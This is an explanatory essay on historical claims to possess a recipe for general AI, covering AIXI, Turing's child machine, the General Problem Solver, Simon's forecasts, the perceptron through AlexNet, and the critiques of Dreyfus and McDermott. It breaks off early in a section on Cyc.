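# Does a design for general AI bring general AI soon? Claimed recipes and what became of them

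## What a design has to supply before it yields general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and carry out about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else, is not general in this sense. Researchers have worked towards AGI since the 1950s, and several have announced that they already had the design and lacked only the money, programmers or computing power to build it. If such a claim is true, AGI ought to arrive fairly soon after somebody pays for it. Judging the claim requires knowing what the design contains and how much work remains.

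Definitions of AGI vary somewhat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as performance at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This definition leaves the ability to learn new tasks implicit.

A system's *architecture* is its parts and the connections between them. Its *content* is what it knows, whether people wrote it in or the system learned it from data. Before training starts, a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has its whole architecture but no content. Training then sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Compute* is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system.

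*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill level, while *learning time* is how long the learner takes to reach it. A program with poor sample efficiency may need five million hands of a card game before it plays well, yet still finish overnight because a computer deals the hands quickly. A robot learning to cook may not be able to practice that fast because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, experiments that can't be simulated precisely enough have to run in real time.

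With these terms one can separate four things that a researcher may mean by "we know how to build it":

- a definition of the goal, which is an exact statement of what the finished system should do;
- a sketch of the parts, such as a memory, a planner and a learning method, with some account of how they connect;
- a working program, which runs and which other people can test;
- a trained system that performs, which has also acquired the content it needs.

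How much work remains depends on what the design already provides. Someone with a program that already learns well may need only data and compute, but someone with only a definition of general intelligence still has to invent a method, and funding can't guarantee that they will.

### AIXI: an exact goal and no method

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, in 2000. His later introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could search every line of play, but would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has stated that problem precisely enough for a search to begin. Hutter suggested AIXI as the missing definition of the problem of AI.

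In this theory an agent and its environment take turns. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. The agent does not know the rules of the environment and assumes only that some computer program could produce them. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give AIXI's choice of action as a single equation, which is easier to read in two pieces. Write *x* for a result, meaning an observation together with its reward, *R* for the total reward in one possible future, from turn *t* to turn *t* + *m*, and *W* for the weight of that future. AIXI's action at turn *t* is then

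$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{x_{t+m}} R \cdot W$$

and the weight is

$$W = \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\;\text{all actions})\;=\;\text{all results}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* is an idealised general-purpose computer, *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The sum over programs includes every one that, given the agent's actions, prints exactly the observations and rewards the agent has had so far, followed by one possible future. Each program's weight is 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so each extra bit halves it. In the upper line, the alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent planning. At each future turn, the agent takes its best action and averages over what the environment may send back.

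Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter program gets eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Pressing the left button earns 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer, so its expected reward is 8/9. Pressing the right button earns nothing under the shorter program and 10 under the longer, so its expected reward is 10/9. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though the shorter program is much more likely.

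Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more total reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Hutter gave an example of why nobody can promise more than this. In one environment, choosing action 0 first brings a reward at every later turn, and choosing action 1 first brings none. In another environment, the rewards are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot do well in both.

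Even the average depends on the choice of the machine *U* that runs the programs, which the formula leaves open, because a program's length varies from one machine to another. For pure prediction this hardly matters, since changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from a fixed habit brings zero reward for ever. AIXI then sticks to the habit as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, and so never learns that the danger isn't real. When its intelligence is measured using a different machine, such an agent can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard.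 Additional exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum in the weight *W* covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually print the next observation. A computer can approach the answer in the limit but cannot determine when it has reached it. Hutter therefore described a bounded version, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Its computation time grows as *t* · 2^*l*. A limit of 100 bits, about the storage needed for a twelve-letter word, allows some 10^30 programs. If the price of computing fell by a factor of four every year, the same budget would allow only two more bits each year. In *One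 Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

Veness and colleagues built a working program from the theory by replacing both halves of the formula with something that takes less computation. They replaced the set of all possible programs with a mixture of simple statistical models, which predict the next bit from at most the last 96 bits of experience. They replaced the complete look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. They also had to add random exploration by hand, because the full Bayesian treatment of exploration required too much computation. The program started each task without knowing the rules. It came close to the best possible play on eight small tasks, six of which are in the table.

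| Task | What the program had to do | Turns of experience | Search time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only the walls around its own cell | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent with one predictable habit | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without any sight of its position | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | Listen at two doors, then open the one without the tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
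| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | Play second in a three-card poker game against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the program could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is rewarded. Veness and colleagues wrote that their statistical models would need prohibitive amounts of experience in a complicated environment, and that it was unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

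AIXI, a complete definition of the goal, led after about nine years to a program that mastered noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter himself, compare AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a way to build a modern engine. They say that training a very large network to predict text can count as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. But they call this argument incomplete, and they grant that AIXI's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

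### Turing's child machine: a sketch with a price

Half a century before AIXI, Alan Turing had taken the opposite approach, offering a rough sketch and an estimate of the labour. Turing (1950) aimed for a machine that could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough, roughly half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that the machines of his day were already fast enough. He considered the remaining problem "mainly one of programming".

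Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that at that rate, sixty workers could write the whole adult mind in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits (60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years). He was estimating the work needed to write all the content by hand, and he wanted a faster method.

Turing's alternative was to write a program for the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. In present terms, he proposed to build the architecture and let the machine learn the content. Rewards and punishments would do part of the teaching, but they carry very little information,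 so the teacher would also need a language for giving the machine orders. Turing left open whether the machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference from the start.

Turing's estimate of the work did not include the number of attempts needed, though he acknowledged that he did not expect a good child machine on the first. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, but hoped it would go faster because an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness. If a candidate can be judged only after a long education, each failure means repeating the teaching as well as the programming, and the number of failures largely determines the total work. Turing had built a small child machine and taught it a few things, but he wrote that his teaching methods were too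 unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful.

### From a recipe to fast progress: five conditions

A claim to have a recipe, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made for his own design, implies rapid progress only if several things are true together. One can put them as five conditions:

1. The list of parts is complete.
2. Each part works.
3. The parts work together.
4. The system learns fast enough from data that its builders can get.
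5. The builders can afford the compute.

The earlier examples show how a project can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The program that Veness and colleagues wrote had a predictor and a planner that worked separately and together, and it ran on an ordinary workstation. For real images it would have failed the fourth condition, because it could not have obtained the experience it needed. The bounded version of AIXI fails the fifth. Turing's child machine failed the first, since he was still asking what the child should contain.

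An inventor can have good reasons for every step of a plan and still be wrong to expect the plan to succeed. If the five conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. To be 80% sure of all five, one would need to be about 96% sure of each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls the misuse of this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gave Trump a less than 2% chance of winning the nomination. Once he had passed four of the stages, the same method implied 25%, while prediction markets stood at 74%.

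The mistake is in the probabilities being multiplied. The probability of the fifth stage should assume that the first four have succeeded, which usually makes the fifth more likely. In a passage quoted in the blogger jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his old beliefs about Trump instead of the beliefs he would hold by then. People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* observes that the market price implied about 80% for winning enough delegates and then 90% for getting through the convention, which would have sounded overconfident to many readers. The number of stages is also partly arbitrary, and a sceptic who splits the five conditions into ten, keeping 80% for each, lowers the total from 33% to 11%.

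The correction can be large for AGI recipes. Suppose somebody gives the first condition an 80% chance of holding, the next two 90% each, and the last two 95% each, where every figure after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all five hold is then 58%. If each condition is instead given 80% without assuming anything about the others, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if all five fail in the same circumstances, and zero if exactly one of them fails in every case.

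The links between the conditions can raise or lower a design's chances. Parts that work well alone are probably more likely to work together, which raises the overall chance of success. But making a design more complete can also increase the compute it needs. AIXI considers every computable environment, and for that reason nobody can run it. Veness and colleagues made it practical to run by leaving most environments out. For a design of this sort, evidence that the list of parts is complete should lower one's confidence that there is enough compute to run it.

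The other reply to the multiplication is that a project may not need every stage as listed, or may succeed by another route. A team with an incomplete list of parts can discover the missing part while building, as Turing expected to do. Different teams can also try different recipes. If four independent recipes each had a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 80%. Independence is doubtful here too, since all four might fail for the same reason, such as learning too slowly from the data that people can collect. If the routes are separate, having several makes it more likely that somebody builds AGI soon, but it doesn't make a particular inventor's recipe more likely to work.

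## Two recipes of the 1950s: the General Problem Solver and the perceptron

Turing left open how much logic a child machine should have at the start and how much it should learn. At the end of the 1950s, within about a year of each other, two groups in the United States announced designs based on opposite answers. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that searches for a series of steps leading to a goal. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron, a network of simple units that learns from examples to sort images. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later wrote that one school modeled intelligence as problem solving and used logic, while the other modeled it as learning and used statistics.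 Both designs soon ran on computers, which took them further than Turing's sketch.

### Means-ends analysis on a small puzzle

GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, an earlier program by the same three men that looked for proofs in formal logic. The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but don't guarantee that it succeeds. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a critical survey for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) reported that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. He added that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

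With GPS, the three men tried to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular problem. Their method, means-ends analysis, runs as follows:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator, meaning a permitted action, that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, carry it out and go back to step 1.
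4. If they don't hold, make it a new goal to bring them about, and use the same method on that goal.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a small, a medium and a large disk sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the task is to get all three to peg C. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. A person has told the program that a disk on the wrong peg counts as a difference, and that larger disks matter more.

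GPS first compares the start with the goal. All three disks are on the wrong peg, and it starts with the large one, selecting the operator "move the large disk to C". This operator can't be applied while the other two disks lie on top of the large one, so GPS sets a new goal of getting the small and medium disks onto B. The medium disk's position is now the most important difference, but the small disk is in the way. GPS therefore moves the small disk to C, the medium disk to B and the small disk to B, which frees the large disk to move to C. GPS then compares again and finds the medium disk on the wrong peg, again under the small one, so it moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and the small disk to C. This solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible.

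The program wasted no moves because a person had ranked the disks for it. If the person ranks the small disk first, the program moves it to C at once and then has to move it away again to reach the other disks.

In their book *GPS* (1969), George Ernst and Newell tested a later version of the program on eleven tasks to see how widely the method applied. For each task, they had to write out a way of describing situations, the operators and their conditions, the differences that mattered and their order of importance, and usually a table linking differences to operators.

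| Task | What GPS had to do | What people wrote in, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Ferry six people over a river, never leaving missionaries outnumbered | Who is on which bank; the permitted boatloads |
| Father and sons | Get a heavy man and two lighter boys over a river | Their weights and the boat's limit |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks | The legal moves; larger disks first |
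| Monkey and bananas | Reach bananas that hang too high | Places in the room; walking, pushing a box, climbing |
| Water jugs | Measure an exact amount with two jugs | The jugs' sizes; filling, emptying, pouring |
| Three coins | Make three coins match in exactly three moves, turning two each time | The faces showing; the pairs one may turn |
| Integration | Integrate a simple formula | Standard integrals and rules of algebra |
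| Logic | Prove a theorem | Rules of inference |
| Parsing | Find the grammatical structure of a sentence | A small grammar and the class of each word |
| Letter series | Continue a series of letters | Relations such as "same letter" and "next letter" |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Cross seven bridges once each | Which bridge joins which banks |

GPS solved the first ten. It found no solution to the last, which Euler proved unsolvable in the eighteenth century. This is an impressive range for one program of the 1960s. But the puzzles are small (missionaries and cannibals has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements of people and boat), and somebody had already put each one into a form the program could search.

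Describing a problem for GPS could be most of the work of solving it. One example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program whose only operator is "place a domino" has an enormous number of layouts to try. A person who thinks of the colours can solve the puzzle quickly. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists. GPS had no way to detect that colour mattered unless somebody put colour into the description. By the mid-1960s Newell was himself asking where a good description of a problem comes from.

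Dreyfus quotes a December 1962 paper in which Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising GPS and related programs were still at least partly unsolved. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a biographical memoir, describes his later career as a long effort to overcome the limits that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on this in the 1990s, with a newer system called Soar.

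### Simon's forecasts

Simon had announced much more than a puzzle solver on 14 November 1957, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon first complained that management science could handle problems with a numerical goal and a known method of calculation, but that the decisions that matter most to executives have vague goals and no such method. He then said that he and his colleagues had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve such problems, and that any large, fast computer could run programs based on it. He warned that successful examples were still very few.

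On this basis he made four forecasts for the next ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

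According to The Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), the chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. That was forty years after the talk instead of ten. When the theorem forecast came true depends largely on what counts as "important". One candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that William McCune's program EQP settled in 1996, although people had posed the question. Dreyfus shows how loosely people judged such results at the time. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about AD 300. The other two forecasts have no date that everyone would accept.

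Simon also made a larger claim, that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early forecasts against their original sources in his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that Simon gave no number of years. He also partly defends Simon over his famous 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. Even so, Muehlhauser interprets the 1957 talk as expressing Simon's optimism that highly general systems were a few decades away.

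Simon had little evidence for his claim about chess. By 1957 one program had beaten a beginner on a reduced board, and another had played two passable amateur games. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own chess program, which they had not finished debugging. They wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. According to Dreyfus, a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves in October 1960.

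### Combinatorial explosion

The jump in difficulty from a small board to a full one is larger than it looks. If a problem offers ten choices at each step and a solution takes twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible paths. A computer that checks a billion paths a second needs more than 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times as fast needs about three years, but three more steps bring the time back to more than 3,000 years, because each added step cancels a tenfold increase in speed.

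Heuristics were supposed to solve this. If a rule of thumb reduces the ten choices to the three most promising, only about 3.5 billion paths remain (3^20), and the same computer finishes in under four seconds. But the rule must never discard the right choice. If only one path leads to the solution and the rule keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, that path has about a 36% chance of surviving all twenty steps. A more cautious rule keeps more branches, so the number of paths explodes again. Dreyfus described this problem in chess programs in 1965, when every heuristic in use either excluded some good moves or risked exponential growth.

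Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem by doing something other than searching. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus took a recorded player who begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and asked how the player had noticed. Checking each piece in turn would have used up much of the 100. Dreyfus concluded that the player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, using a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out moves. Programs could only count out. He found a similar gap in logic problems, where Newell and Simon compared GPS's steps with a person's spoken reasoning. When the person corrected an earlier step, Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this.

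This has held up quite well as an account of people, but it was wrong about what search could achieve in chess. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips, skipped branches that could not affect the result, and beat the world champion mainly by calculating moves ahead. Of the five conditions for a recipe to bring fast progress, chess by search had lacked only affordable compute, which forty years of faster hardware supplied. But the program played only chess. Its success did not support the expectation of some early researchers that whoever understood great chess would have the core of human intelligence.

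### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958) started from a different problem, how to recognize shapes. A person can recognize a square anywhere in view, at any size and angle. Comparing an image with a stored library of every possible square would be hopelessly cumbersome, so Rosenblatt wanted a machine that learns the category from a sample.

Rosenblatt's perceptron has three groups of units. Sensory points respond to light, and each connects to association units through wiring that he chose at random. The association units send signals to response units, which indicate, for example, "square" or "circle". In the 1958 version, every association unit has a "value", the strength of its output, which grows whenever the unit is active. The experimenter shows a square and forces the correct response, and feedback makes the units that support this response gain value faster than the others. A new square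 tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the perceptron usually gives the correct response.

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, should be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both rates should approach 88.7%, and with more units they should approach 100%. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed his main predictions.

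He soon replaced this rule with one that corrects errors, which became the standard perceptron rule. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the inputs to a response unit, *w*₁, *w*₂ for the weights on them, and *b* for a constant. The unit's answer *y* is 1 if the sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If the right answer is *t*, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$$

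and *b* changes by η(*t* − *y*), where η is a fixed step size. A correct answer changes nothing. After a wrong 0, the weights on the active inputs go up, and after a wrong 1 they go down. If any set of weights gives the right answer on every training example, this rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

The press heard of the perceptron before the machine existed. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an essay on the machine's history, the Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958, where Rosenblatt demonstrated the idea on an IBM 704 computer. The computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day the *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported that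 the first perceptron would cost $100,000 and be ready in about a year.

Some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt's own article, not just from reporters. It introduced the perceptron as a machine that responds "like the human mind". He claimed there was a proof that, with one small change to the rule, a perceptron would form meaningful concepts in any environment without human training. He listed possible uses: reading handwriting, obeying spoken commands, translating speech, writing abstracts for scientists, flying aircraft and exploring space. But he also wrote that such speculation could not yet be evaluated, that nobody should expect practical applications soon, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

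The machine that followed, the Mark I, worked. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a room-sized device with a grid of 400 light sensors and, behind them, 512 association units and eight response units. Electric motors turned the dials that stored what it had learned. *The machine that learned too early* reports that it was 99.8% accurate at telling squares from circles, and 100% accurate at telling the letter X from the letter E after 20 training examples.

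### What a single layer cannot learn

Give a response unit two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask it to answer 1 when exactly one of them is on. This function is the *exclusive or*. The four cases impose four requirements on the weights:

- inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: *b* ≤ 0
- inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

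Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is greater than −*b*. Since *b* is zero or less, −*b* is zero or more, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero. This contradicts the last line, so no weights work.

The learning rule doesn't detect this. With all weights starting at zero and a step size of 1, it falls into a loop by the end of its second pass through the four cases. Every later pass looks like this one, which starts from *w*₁ = −1, *w*₂ = 0 and *b* = 1:

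| Inputs | Right answer | Sum | Answer | *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The unit gets all four cases wrong and ends with the weights it began with.

A middle layer removes the difficulty. One middle unit outputs 1 when at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 when both are on. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first and compares the result with one half. Rosenblatt's machine had a middle layer of association units, but their wiring was random and was not trained, so the machine could have the right units only by chance. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in *Perceptrons* (1969) how unreliable this is. For example, a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even only if at least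 one association unit connects to every point. Muehlhauser cites the account in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that research funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing after *Perceptrons* appeared.

### From the perceptron to AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network, AlexNet, in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. Each program could name five categories per picture, and AlexNet's five left out the right one 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was essentially what Rosenblatt had proposed, layers of simple units that learn from examples to sort images. But it came 54 years later, and its makers had at least three things that Rosenblatt lacked.

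One was a way to train the middle layers. Researchers knew about this gap early. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that a pattern-recognition program could get adequate features (the properties of an image on which it bases its decision) only from a human programmer. Backpropagation lets the network learn its own features. It replaces the abrupt step from 0 to 1 with a smooth function *f*, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. One can then work out how much the final error depends on each unit's sum. Call this quantity δ. For an output unit it follows directly from the error. For a middle unit *j*, whose sum is *s*ⱼ, it is

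$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

where *k* runs over the units that *j* feeds into. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, and each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. The alternative, changing one weight at a time to see what happens, would need 60 million trial runs for every correction in a network of AlexNet's size. Backpropagation gets the same information for the cost of a few. Paul Werbos had described the use of this method for neural networks in 1974, but it became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams.

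That still left 26 years. Within the first three, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had a network with several trained layers that read handwritten digits from postal codes, but recognizing ordinary objects in photographs took far more data and compute.

| System | Adjustable weights | Labelled training examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron, about 1960 | At most about 4,100 | 20 for the letters X and E | Motor-driven dials |
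| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | About 9,800 | 7,291 | Three days on a workstation |
| AlexNet, 2012 | About 60 million | 1.2 million | Five to six days on two graphics cards |

The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues first presented in 2009. They took the pictures from the internet and paid people online to check what each one showed. In 1958 there was no such supply of digital photographs and no cheap way to hire thousands of labellers. Training AlexNet took nearly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 additions a second, would have needed more than a million years to do that many.

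So the perceptron fell short on several of the five conditions. The list of parts lacked a method for training the middle layers, the data did not exist, and nobody could have paid for the compute. Rosenblatt's forecast was also wrong about human training. He had hoped for a machine that forms its concepts without it, but AlexNet depended on more than a million human labels. AlexNet also did only one thing, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Large language models, which are also trained by backpropagation, came later.

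### Dreyfus, McDermott and the evidence of a first success

Dreyfus argued that the forecasts of the 1950s failed because researchers assumed an early success had put them on a clear path to their final goal. In 1965 he mocked a definition of progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, writing that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this error the *first-step fallacy*. On this view, a limited early success does not justify predicting that the whole project will succeed, because a serious obstacle may lie ahead.

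Bar-Hillel had watched this happen in machine translation, where workers solved many problems in the first years and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the field by 1964, and the main result was learning how complicated grammar and meaning are. People naturally do the easy parts first, so the share of problems solved overstates the share of the work done.

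An early success on toy problems is evidence that an approach will lead to general intelligence, but it is weak evidence if dead ends succeed nearly as often. Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in ten would eventually lead to general intelligence, that 90% of the approaches that would work succeed on toy problems, and that 60% of the others do too. Seeing a toy success then raises the chance that an approach would work from 10% to about 14%.

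GPS fits Dreyfus's argument closely. It succeeded on problems that were small enough to search and already in a form that suited it, and the decisions that Simon's executives faced had neither feature. The perceptron fits less well. Its early success was just as limited, covering squares, circles and a few letters, but the approach turned out to be broadly right. Someone who dismissed it as a dead end would have been right about the next ten years, and even the next thirty, but wrong about where the idea led. The fallacy is to forecast confidently from early success. Pointing it out doesn't show that the last step is impossible, though Dreyfus tended to write as if it did. As late as 2012, the year of AlexNet, he wrote that there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI at all.

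Dreyfus's reasons also held up only in part. Muehlhauser judges that the 1965 critique was largely correct about the methods of the day, "for roughly the right reasons", and that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that runs hand-written symbolic rules. Papert was much harsher. In his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as proof that none could. Image recognition supports Papert's charge to some extent. Dreyfus thought Selfridge and Neisser were too optimistic in thinking that finding features was the main difficulty, because a program that generated its own features already existed and still worked by rigid enumeration. But learned features turned out to be central to AlexNet, which ran on ordinary digital hardware.

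Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. Muehlhauser quotes him as suggesting in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, with each function spread over many components. In 1963 Shannon called the imitation of nerve networks important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. His caution about the timing and his openness to the approach both held up well.

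In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to programs with flattering names. He thought GPS should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused less excitement. He also complained about papers that describe a grand system and admit near the end that only a preliminary version runs. He wrote that researchers behave as if finding the faults of version one were the same as having written version two. Besides exaggerating, such a paper makes the problem look solved, so others have little credit to gain from solving it properly, and they have no working program to build on.

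A reader in 1958 who applied McDermott's standard and counted only what ran would have discounted much of both announcements and believed neither forecast. GPS ran, but the general theory of ill-structured problems was still only planned, and the chess program on which Simon based his extrapolation was unfinished. Rosenblatt had a simulation that sorted simple shapes, but his translator and robot explorer were more distant plans.

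The same reader could not have told which of the two unwritten successors was worth waiting for. Minsky and Papert, who were sceptical of perceptrons, faced the same problem. Their proofs covered only perceptrons with one trained layer. They expected the extension to several layers to be sterile, but they said openly that this was an intuition and that somebody should test it.

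## Cyc: common sense written in by hand

The General Problem Solver had a general method, but people had to supply the knowledge each problem needed. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project that emphasized knowledge over method. He thought machines learned slowly because they had very little knowledge, and that better methods alone would not help. In his view, people would have to write everyday knowledge into a computer by hand until it held enough to read and learn for itself. Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved to Lenat's own company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Lenat worked on it until his death in August 2023.

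### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat came to this view through two earlier programs. AM, the Automated Mathematician, was his doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. It started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly more general one may be more interesting. AM kept a list of tasks, carried out the most promising one, and added any new concepts and tasks that resulted. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It was Lenat, watching the runs, who recognised the primes in the output and named them. After a while AM produced little except trivial arithmetic. Lenat added new heuristics, but each time they revived it only briefly.

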